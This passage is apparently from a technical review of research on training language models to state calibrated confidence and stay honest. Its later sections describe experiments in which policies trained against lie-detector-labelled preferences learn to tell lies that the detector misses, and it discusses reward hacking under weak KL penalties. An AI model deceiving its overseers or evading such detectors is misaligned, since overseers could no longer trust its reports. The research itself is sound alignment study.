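| Fine-tuning with some "I don't know" labels | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as wrong | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL produced 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than the reward that treated abstention as an error. Without retrieved documents, it averaged 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong over four benchmarks, compared with 32.1% right and 53.1% wrong for prompting alone. In that setting, nearly all of the improvement came from replacing false answers with abstentions.

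Changing the reward for abstaining to −0.5 or 0.5 moves the theoretical threshold to 25% or 75%. As expected, the trained models abstained more often as the reward rose, on 15.4% of questions at −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. But an abstention shows only that the model's confidence was probably below the threshold its developer chose. If the model stated a probability instead, a doctor and a quiz player could apply different thresholds to the same answer.

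The researchers also replaced the language model that judged correctness with a simple rule-based checker. The model being trained then abstained on the vast majority of questions. Only 3.6% of its responses were wrong, but almost none were right. This could happen if the checker rejected right answers because of their wording. If it rejected half of them, even an answer the model was sure of would pass only half the time and earn no more reward on average than "I don't know".

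### Scoring confidence against the model's own consistency

A reward can also compare stated confidence with the model's behaviour instead of the truth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research (2026) sampled several responses to each question and measured how consistently those responses supported each sentence. A sentence's stated confidence is faithful if it is close to that consistency. The researchers rewarded faithfulness together with accuracy, calibration against the truth and correct formatting.

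Their addition, metacognitive feedback, asks the model to predict the share of its sentences whose confidence is faithful. If a response is more faithful than the average for its group, the update multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the actual share is 80%, a prediction of 80% doubles the advantage and a prediction of 30% multiplies it by 1.75. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so an accurate prediction can't make up for low faithfulness.

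The researchers trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset, and tested them on ten datasets. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.60 before training, 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement learning with these rewards and 0.84 with metacognitive feedback. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. Ordinary training raised Qwen's score on PopQA to 0.75, but the improvement didn't carry over to most of the other datasets. With prompts designed to improve faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, though both answered more questions correctly than the small models.

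Some of the gain may come from the multiplier giving extra weight to faithfulness, whatever the model predicts. Training with a constant multiplier would help test this. Accuracy also depended on the choice of training questions. Qwen's accuracy was 57% when Liu and colleagues chose the questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest or lowest, and 23% when the questions were chosen at random.

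Stated confidence can be faithful even when the answer is false. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample should state 100% confidence to be faithful. Agreeing in every sample with a user who insists on Sydney would also count as consistency. For Llama, metacognitive feedback made stated confidence more faithful than ordinary training did, but the model's consistency predicted correctness less well, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20. For Qwen, the Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.19.

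A related method trains the model to report separately on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. OpenAI presents it as a way to reveal cases in which the final output looks correct but the model reached it the wrong way. In principle, a separate report has an advantage over an admission inside the answer, because developers can reward the report's accuracy without lowering the answer's score. But the model can report only the problems it detects. If it mistook a false premise for a true one, it could sincerely report that nothing went wrong.

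### Whether stated confidence tracks the evidence

Rewarding stated confidence is most useful if the number comes to reflect the evidence for the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that in existing models the number often reflects the model's commitment to its answer instead. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice when it answered and stated its confidence.

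Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two multiple-choice tests. Confidence stated on a ten-level verbal scale separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65. The probability the model gave its chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the option's probability. Reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found, in four models, that adding stated confidence to calibrated probabilities improved predictions of abstention, although stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at identifying right answers.

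This kind of difference can appear even if stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the rest, and withholds every answer below 75%. Its confidence predicts whether it withholds an answer with an AUROC of 1, but predicts whether the answer is correct with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some 60% answers are right and some 90% answers are wrong.

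Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option's probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of the option's probability that stated confidence could account for, the remainder predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

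Random error in the model's self-assessment could produce the same result. If the stated number and the later decision both depend on one noisy estimate, errors in that estimate will predict abstention but not correctness. Either way, this part of the number can help a user predict what the model will do, but not judge whether its answer is right.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B fit this account. A probe on the activations immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe at the same point predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated. Moving the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, but not with the option's probability, changed how often the model abstained. The correctness probe did about as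 well as all the model's confidence measures combined, so there was little sign that the activations at that point held further knowledge that training could draw out.

Kumaran tested existing models and did not train any with a scoring rule. The RLCR results suggest that such training can make stated confidence more informative about correctness, but they don't show whether it also shrinks the part of stated confidence related to commitment. Researchers could find out by running the two-stage test on the same model before and after RLCR.

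### Transfer to new tasks

A policy trained with a scoring rule learns to state good probabilities on its training questions but may not do so on others. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21 on the other tasks, which was about half the base model's but still large for anyone who wants to act on the stated confidence. After training on mathematics, the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25 on other kinds of question. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so the stated probabilities added up to more than 100%.

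A model's calibration can differ greatly even between sets of questions of the same general kind. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B before any training to improve it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.178 on TriviaQA, where the model got 73% of answers right, and 0.661 on SimpleQA, where it got 7% right. Xi and colleagues also cite Jang and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model to state its empirical accuracy did not carry over between families of tasks.

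The decision to abstain transferred better in one test. After training on CRAG, the TruthRL model answered 84.6% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly and 12.7% wrongly, compared with 83.0% and 16.3% for prompting alone. The model fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the same problems. Faithfulness to the model's own consistency also transferred well, scoring above 0.80 on all ten datasets after training with metacognitive feedback on PopQA alone. It may generalise more easily because a model can be consistent on a new subject without being right about it.

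In these experiments, no user pressed for a particular answer, so they give little evidence about sycophancy, where such pressure may change both the model's answer and its stated confidence. A checked reward could cover such conversations if developers added wrong opinions to the training prompts and kept scoring the answers against the truth.

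## Distilling an internal signal into what the model says

A scoring rule rewards better confidence estimates, but the model has to find them by trial and error. If a probe can already read a well-calibrated confidence from the model's activations, developers can instead train the model to state the probe's number. Xi and colleagues call their version "probe-guided self-distillation". After training, the model works without the probe.

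Their probe is a logistic regression on the activations of the reasoning model Qwen3-14B at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning is complete. They trained it on about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA questions, which another language model had marked against reference answers. The table compares the probe's scores with the model's stated confidence on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. None of the probe's training data came from the last three.

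| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |

The model's stated confidence stayed high on datasets where it got few answers right, while the probe's scores fell roughly in line with accuracy.

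### Overwriting the stated confidence

To make the training data, Xi and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions. Each response contained reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe scored every response. A program then replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end of the response and wherever the reasoning mentioned a confidence.

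One question was which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. The answer is Glasgow, but the model chose York, said it wasn't entirely certain and gave a confidence of 85. The probe scored this response at 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66 in both places and left York as the answer. The example therefore trains the model to be less sure of York, but not to say Glasgow. About a third of answers with a score of 66 should be wrong, so York being wrong doesn't by itself make the score a mistake.

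Changing only the numbers can make a response contradict itself, for example by calling an answer "definitely true" and then giving it a confidence of 35. The researchers therefore filtered the responses to each question, starting with the one whose score was closest to the question's average. They rejected a response if its reasoning contained several confidence figures or contradicted the final one. Another language model then rated how well the wording fitted the new number, and the researchers added the first response with a perfect rating to the training set. The filter had no access to the correct answers. It left one response for almost every question, and the researchers used 10,000 of them.

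They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, the pretrained checkpoint of the same family, on these responses and gave the final confidence three times the normal weight. In a second version, they labeled each response with the average probe score of all 20 responses to its question instead of its own score. The table shows the results with different labels. "In domain" means TriviaQA, and "out of domain" is the average of the other three datasets.

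| Confidence in the training data | ECE in domain | ECE out of domain | AUROC out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of the question's samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe score of the response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score of the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

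Ministral-3-8B, a model from a different developer, improved similarly, from 0.634 to 0.140 out of domain and to 0.089 with question-level labels. The trained model, or student, did not quite match its teacher, the probe, which had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.062 on Qwen.

### Why a less accurate label taught better

Fine-tuning on responses that kept their original confidence barely improved calibration, so the improvement came from the new confidence numbers. That control also lacked the extra weight on the final confidence, but removing the weight alone raised the out-of-domain ECE only from 0.113 to 0.129. With or without the new numbers, the student also answered about two percentage points more out-of-domain questions correctly than the original model, which suggests that the base checkpoint was the reason.

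The student trained on probe scores had half the out-of-domain ECE of the one trained on the share of sampled answers that were right, even though that share is a better estimate of how often the model answers a question correctly. When Xi and colleagues checked both labels against held-out samples, the typical error was 0.077 for a share based on ten samples and 0.187 for the average of ten probe scores.

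The two labels differ in how they rank the responses and in how widely their values spread, so the researchers built hybrids that took the ranking from one and the values from the other. Combining the sampled-accuracy ranking with the probe's values left the out-of-domain ECE at 0.233. Combining the probe's ranking with the sampled-accuracy values lowered it to 0.145, so most of the probe's advantage came from its ranking.

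Xi and colleagues' explanation is that a student can learn only what its own representations distinguish. Suppose the model answers one obscure question correctly 40% of the time and another never, but its activations look alike on both. Sampled accuracy labels them 40 and 0, while the probe gives each about 20. The student can learn to state 20 for questions like these, but it can match 40 and 0 only by memorising them, which won't help it with new questions. The student trained on probe scores fit its labels more closely, with a correlation of 0.92, against 0.86 for the student trained on sampled accuracy. On training questions that the model almost never got right, the student trained on sampled accuracy missed its labels by 0.27 on average, against 0.14 for the other student. Xi and colleagues say that these results fit the explanation but do not prove it.

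Training a model's final confidence directly against whether its answer was right may achieve much of the same calibration without a probe. They also tested ConfTuner, which does this using a form of the Brier score. Its out-of-domain ECE was 0.125, close to that of the probe's student, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.815. A probe-trained student that started from the same reasoning model as ConfTuner did slightly worse on ECE (0.135) and clearly worse on AUROC (0.774). But ConfTuner was less consistent than the probe's student. When its reasoning mentioned a confidence, the final number differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe's student. The ConfTuner results come from a single run.

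Probe-guided self-distillation also needs the truth, because its probe learned from answers marked for correctness. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) carried out only the earlier step of training probes. Llama 2 7B answered questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. The researchers labeled the responses by matching them with reference answers and by asking another language model whether the passage supported them, then trained five kinds of probe on the saved activations. Because the main labels were the other model's judgments, a probe could also learn that model's mistakes. The probes took at most a few thousandths of a second per response, while generating a response took more than four seconds. Despite the title, this training did not change the language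 model, so its representations and answers stayed the same.

### Which questions the model knows, but not which answer is right

A probe's high overall AUROC may come mainly from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't, as in David's experiment with easy and hard mathematics problems. Xi and colleagues checked this by comparing answers to the same question, using 1,019 questions for which Qwen's ten samples included both right and wrong answers. The probe's AUROC within a question was 0.650, and counting how often each answer appeared did about as well, at 0.637. When they used the probe to choose among 32 responses to each TriviaQA question, its choices were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer and 87.9% for a perfect choice. These results don't settle the dispute over hidden knowledge, because the probe uses activations from before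 the answer instead of testing each proposed answer.

The student can therefore learn to convey that it probably doesn't know which city came first, but rarely that York is wrong and Glasgow is right. This could seriously limit the method's use against sycophancy. A model that knows Australia's capital might still say Sydney because the user did. If its stated confidence mainly reflects whether it knows the answer, it could report high confidence in Sydney. The training and test questions contained no users' opinions, so nobody knows whether the student would do this.

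Distillation also lowered the model's confidence in persistent misconceptions, but left it far too high. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, it stated an average confidence of 0.89. On such questions the probe averaged 0.67 and the student 0.69, although only about one in twenty of the answers was right. This is what one would expect if the activations contain little sign of the error.

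### Certainty copied without its grounds

A model trained to imitate another model's answers can learn their style without the knowledge behind them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style and initially impressed human raters, but their factual accuracy improved much less on targeted tests.

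A similar problem can arise when a model imitates itself. In one common form of self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with the solution added to its prompt. The student writes a response y, and training reduces

Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, z, y₍<t₎))

where z is the solution and y₍<t₎ is the response up to token t. The student learns to predict each token as the teacher would, including the tokens that state its confidence. A teacher that has seen the solution can reasonably state 100%, but a student that solves such problems 30% of the time should state 30%.

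Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured how distillation changes a model's stated confidence on science questions. Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from 90% to 97% after one version of distillation. The researchers blame distillation for severe overconfidence, but accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the model's overconfidence fell from 59 to 48 percentage points.

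Their remedy replaces the confidence given in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with the share of the student's own attempts that were right. Average confidence then fell to 38% while accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the model became somewhat underconfident. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, training on much the same label worked less well than training on a probe's scores. The results are compatible, because sampled accuracy improved calibration in that experiment too, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with probe scores.

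Self-distillation can also remove uncertainty that the model needs. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it could sometimes solve. Without help, it used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" about 183 times per response. With a full solution in the prompt, it used them 9 times. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, either all unaided or all guided by a solution. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test, fell from 55% to 51% with the unaided responses and to 20% with the guided ones. The guided responses left out the doubts and checks that a model needs when it doesn't have the solution.

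When Kim and colleagues instead trained the model on its own responses with the formula above, its expressions of uncertainty fell from 21 to 9 per response, as counted by another language model. They also measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, and they conclude that the model's internal uncertainty also decreased. But in Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, entropy stayed at about 0.10.

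Entropy is an indirect measure of uncertainty, because a model can be unsure how to word a sentence while being sure of its answer. But the missing hedges alone don't explain the fall in entropy. They made up about 1.4% of the original tokens and had 3.5 times the average entropy, so removing them would have lowered the average by only about 0.01. The seven-billion-parameter model had become less uncertain, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% relative to the original model. So training can bring a model's statements closer to its internal state in the wrong way, by removing the internal uncertainty instead of expressing it.

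The direction of the KL divergence may matter here. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes a version of self-distillation that reverses it, penalising the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. That version can push entropy too high.

### Whether the student reports a state

A well-calibrated student might be reporting a state that it computes while answering. It might instead have learned a new mapping from questions to numbers, such as giving a 20 to questions about minor European officials. It could also be basing its number on the hesitation in its own reasoning, since the filter selected responses whose wording matched their numbers.

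The student was trained only on trivia, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. An otherwise similar student that had kept the original numbers reached 0.718. This is some evidence that the student didn't just learn to match confidence levels to trivia topics. Simple features of the text don't seem to fully explain its performance either. On out-of-domain trivia, a classifier given the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities reached only 0.697, compared with 0.783 for the student.

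But question-level labels worked at least as well as labels for individual responses, and the student could reproduce question-level labels just by learning to map questions to numbers. The student also started from a different checkpoint than the one the probe read, so its labels described what another model knew. The two models mostly know the same things, so it is hard to tell whose knowledge the student's confidence reflects. Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, 23 had answers that only the student ever recalled in its reasoning, and 10 had answers that only the original model did.

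Researchers could create a larger difference deliberately. They would make two copies of the finished student and choose 1,000 obscure facts it hasn't learned. They would teach 500 to one copy and the rest to the other, in plain sentences without confidence figures, then ask both copies about all 1,000. If stated confidence reflects the model's internal state, each copy should be more confident about the facts it has learned. If it comes from a fixed mapping from questions to numbers, both copies should give the same numbers.

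Higher confidence on the new facts could still reflect familiarity with the names. As a control, the researchers could train another copy on sentences that mention the same people and places but omit the facts. They could also test whether the student relies on its own wording by holding the reasoning text fixed and moving the activations along the probe's direction. The student's stated confidence should change if it reflects the internal state, but not if it depends only on the text.

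The answer matters in practice because a fixed mapping, even if well calibrated when training ends, would become outdated as soon as developers taught the model new facts or later training made it forget old ones.

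## Lie detectors in preference labelling and the effect of the KL penalty

Distillation teaches a model to state its confidence more accurately, but it doesn't change which answers graders reward. Developers can also use an internal signal earlier, when graders choose between responses. A lie detector, a probe trained on truthful and deceptive responses, reads a model's activations and flags suspicious responses for a more careful grader to check. The reward model still receives only text, but its training labels depend partly on activations. Training on these labels can make a policy honest or teach it to lie in ways the detector misses, depending partly on the KL penalty.

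### What the penalty preserves

The KL penalty compares only output probabilities, so a policy that misreports what it represents incurs no penalty if the reference model would have produced the same words just as often. The penalty therefore preserves only as much honesty as the reference model has. Suppose a developer caps the KL divergence at 0.5. The policy can then lie in at most 22% of its responses if the reference model lies in 1%, and in up to 78% if the reference model lies in 30%. (These limits use the divergence between the two lying rates alone, which is never larger than the divergence between the full distributions.) The penalty also discourages improvement, because removing every lie requires a divergence of at least −log(1 − p), where p is the reference model's lying rate. This minimum is 0.36 for a reference model that lies 30% of the time and 2.3 for one that lies 90% of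 the time.

A cap on the average divergence constrains individual prompts only loosely. If a policy went from lying 1% of the time to 99% on one prompt in a hundred and changed nothing else, the average divergence would rise by only 0.045. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) similarly warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence.

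### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues' main experiment measured how the quality of responses changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models learned from them. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

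best-of-N selection: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient.)

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. The gain is gone at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

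A three-response example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain this pattern. The reference model gives two ordinary responses 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward is higher for the better of the two ordinary responses, so moderate optimisation helps. Under the exponential reweighting formula, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86 at β = 0.03. At β = 0.005, the policy gives the rare response 69% of the time and average quality falls to 0.55.

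Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not fix the reward.

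*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a policy should move when its reward model was trained on M comparisons. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain grows as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further mostly risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

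Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose almost exactly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted nearly as well. If the budget should grow with log M, it should only about double when the data grows 500-fold. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

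In all but the GPT-4 comparison, another reward model defines what counts as a good response. The curves therefore measure how far the proxy departs from that grader, not any gap between the grader and the truth. If the grader gives higher scores to responses that agree with false beliefs, a policy at the top of the curve could still be sycophantic.

### Rare responses with extreme rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average reward above that level and a divergence from the reference model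 below that limit.

For example, suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t², and a policy raises that chance to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. With t = 1,000, 1% of the policy's responses exceed that reward, and its divergence from the reference model is 0.08. With t = 1,000,000, one in 100,000 responses does, and the divergence is 0.00015. The policy otherwise behaves like the reference model, so its true quality barely changes. If the reference model's chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 for both values of t.

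Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the reward have light tails and are independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice. For instance, a grader who shares common misconceptions makes errors that depend on whether the answer is true.

They also examined two openly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with an extreme reward found little to exploit. Producing the highest-reward text it found in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the policies the theorem describes, and they cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed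 Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence, a related measure, also prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails.

### Training on labels from a lie detector

A KL penalty can also fail without extreme rewards, if graders prefer an ordinary kind of false answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025) set up such a case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using DolusChat, their dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, the system prompt for an entertainment app's assistant describes how a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened. "Deceptive" means only that the reply directly contradicts the context,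 but the prompt supplies the facts, which largely rules out ignorance as the explanation.

The researchers used 5% of the data to train the detector, a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It separated truthful from deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.993. But a threshold low enough to catch more than 99% of lies also flagged over 10% of truthful replies, so developers have an incentive to accept a lower catch rate.

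For the rest of the data, Cundy and Gleave simulated two graders. A cheap grader prefers lies to the truth, and an expensive one, who sees only flagged replies, prefers the truth. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for detected lies, but their rewards give 12%.)

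If the detector catches a share T of all lies and the policy cannot predict which ones, a lie earns 2 − 3T on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever T is above a third. A policy that can predict which lies will go undetected still does best by telling those. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their procedure, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), does not remove the incentive to lie.

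They fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies to make a reference model. Then they either trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for GRPO with β = 0.1, or applied DPO to the same comparisons. They did not use the detector after labelling. GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' replies to new prompts were deceptive, and its judgments matched people's 91% of the time. The table gives three examples, each tested on 100 prompts.

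| Training method | Lies caught during labelling (%) | Trained policy's replies that were lies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 | 8 |
| GRPO | 57 | 93 |
| DPO | 82 | 15 |

With GRPO, deception jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. The exact threshold is uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives figures closer to 60% or 70%. At all these catch rates, lies told at random would have received less reward than the truth. The policies must therefore have learned which kinds of lie the detector tended to miss, and their lies did almost always pass the detector used in labelling.

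The policy in the second row only partly evaded the detector. Many of its lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above typical truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic catch rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to DPO's fixed pairs, from which the policy mostly learns the average preference for or against lying, whereas GRPO lets the policy explore and discover which lies get past the detector.

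A more accurate reward model can make the policy less honest. When the researchers trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy comparisons, GRPO produced mostly honest policies only if the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. This reward model predicted more accurately which lies went undetected, and the policy could exploit that.

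### How the penalty changed the result

Cundy and Gleave then varied β with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. Deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. At the lowest values of β, the replies also became formulaic, with the same template filled in for each prompt. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β had much less effect. DPO's deception rate hardly changed with β.

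The idealised formula suggests why the penalty had such a large effect. Suppose the reference model tells undetected lies 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 above the truth, as the labels were meant to teach it. The optimal policy would tell such lies 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 7% at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at the default of β = 0.1. For a policy to stay honest at that default, training must have stopped short of the optimum, or the reward model must have failed to single out the undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave favour the second explanation for the more accurate detector, because that detector left few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

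The result also depended on a fairly honest reference model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been trained for honesty. Before the experiment it lied on 22% of the prompts, often where the context said somebody was forcing the assistant to lie, or where the lie was harmless. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies could have made this worse, because about 30% of them are deceptive when the detector catches 70% of lies. But the fine-tuned model did not learn to lie at a substantial rate, which surprised the researchers. If it had, a strong KL penalty would have kept the policy close to a dishonest reference.

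### Whose activations the detector read

These experiments do not show that the policy learned to hide its own internal state. In all the detector results Cundy and Gleave report, the detector reads the original model's activations as that model processes the policy's reply. Those activations depend only on the text, so the policy could evade the detector just by choosing different words, and its own activations might still represent the truth clearly. Cundy and Gleave did plot the same probe's scores on three policies' own activations, but they did not test whether the policies had learned to conceal anything there.

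Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether this choice affected the results. They retrained the probe on the trained policy's activations for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the rate of undetected deception stayed the same within the variation between runs. The lies that the retrained probe missed are weak evidence of concealment, because a probe on the original model, which was under no training pressure to hide anything, missed them equally often. The detector's training data may simply have covered lies of this kind poorly.

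Including a probe's score in the training reward gives a policy a more direct incentive to change the activations the probe reads. KL regularisation matters in this setting too.

### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. A fixed β lets some models move further from their starting point than others, so they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of replies from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend, and the 405B result comes from a single run.

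Cundy and Gleave had worried that larger reward models would get better at recognising lies that the detector misses. This did happen at lower catch rates, but the larger reference models also lied less. A regression over many runs suggests that the reference model's own deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies were about equally important. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the researchers could not distinguish the two effects. The analysis is observational, so something else may have driven both, but it fits the view that a KL penalty passes on to the trained model whatever honesty the reference model has.

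One version of the procedure penalises every flagged reply without using an expensive grader. It left about as much undetected deception as the original, roughly 10 to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. Training the detector still requires reliable labels.

Detectors worked less well on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on the MASK benchmark and applied them to DolusChat. The resulting policies were about as honest as before, but for Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90% of lies also flagged over 30% of truthful replies. When the detector was trained on other models' replies and the policy was trained on its own replies, the detector for the 8B model flagged more than half of the truthful replies when set to catch a high share of lies.

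The detector's performance on unprompted deception is more worrying. It almost always scored a lie above a truthful reply to the same prompt when the model had been instructed to lie, but it did little better than chance when a model deceived without instructions. The sample of unprompted cases was small, and some labels look doubtful. In one printed example, the reply classed as deceptive openly discloses the sensitive fact. Still, developers most need to catch unprompted misreports, and a detector with an AUROC above 0.98 on DolusChat may miss many of them.

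Neither study tested sycophancy or hallucination directly. The relevant fact was always in the prompt, and users did not press the model to accept a false belief. A detector trained on such conversations might fail when a user's opinion changes which answer the model retrieves, and it has nothing to detect when the model doesn't know the fact.

### Strong penalties in reasoning training

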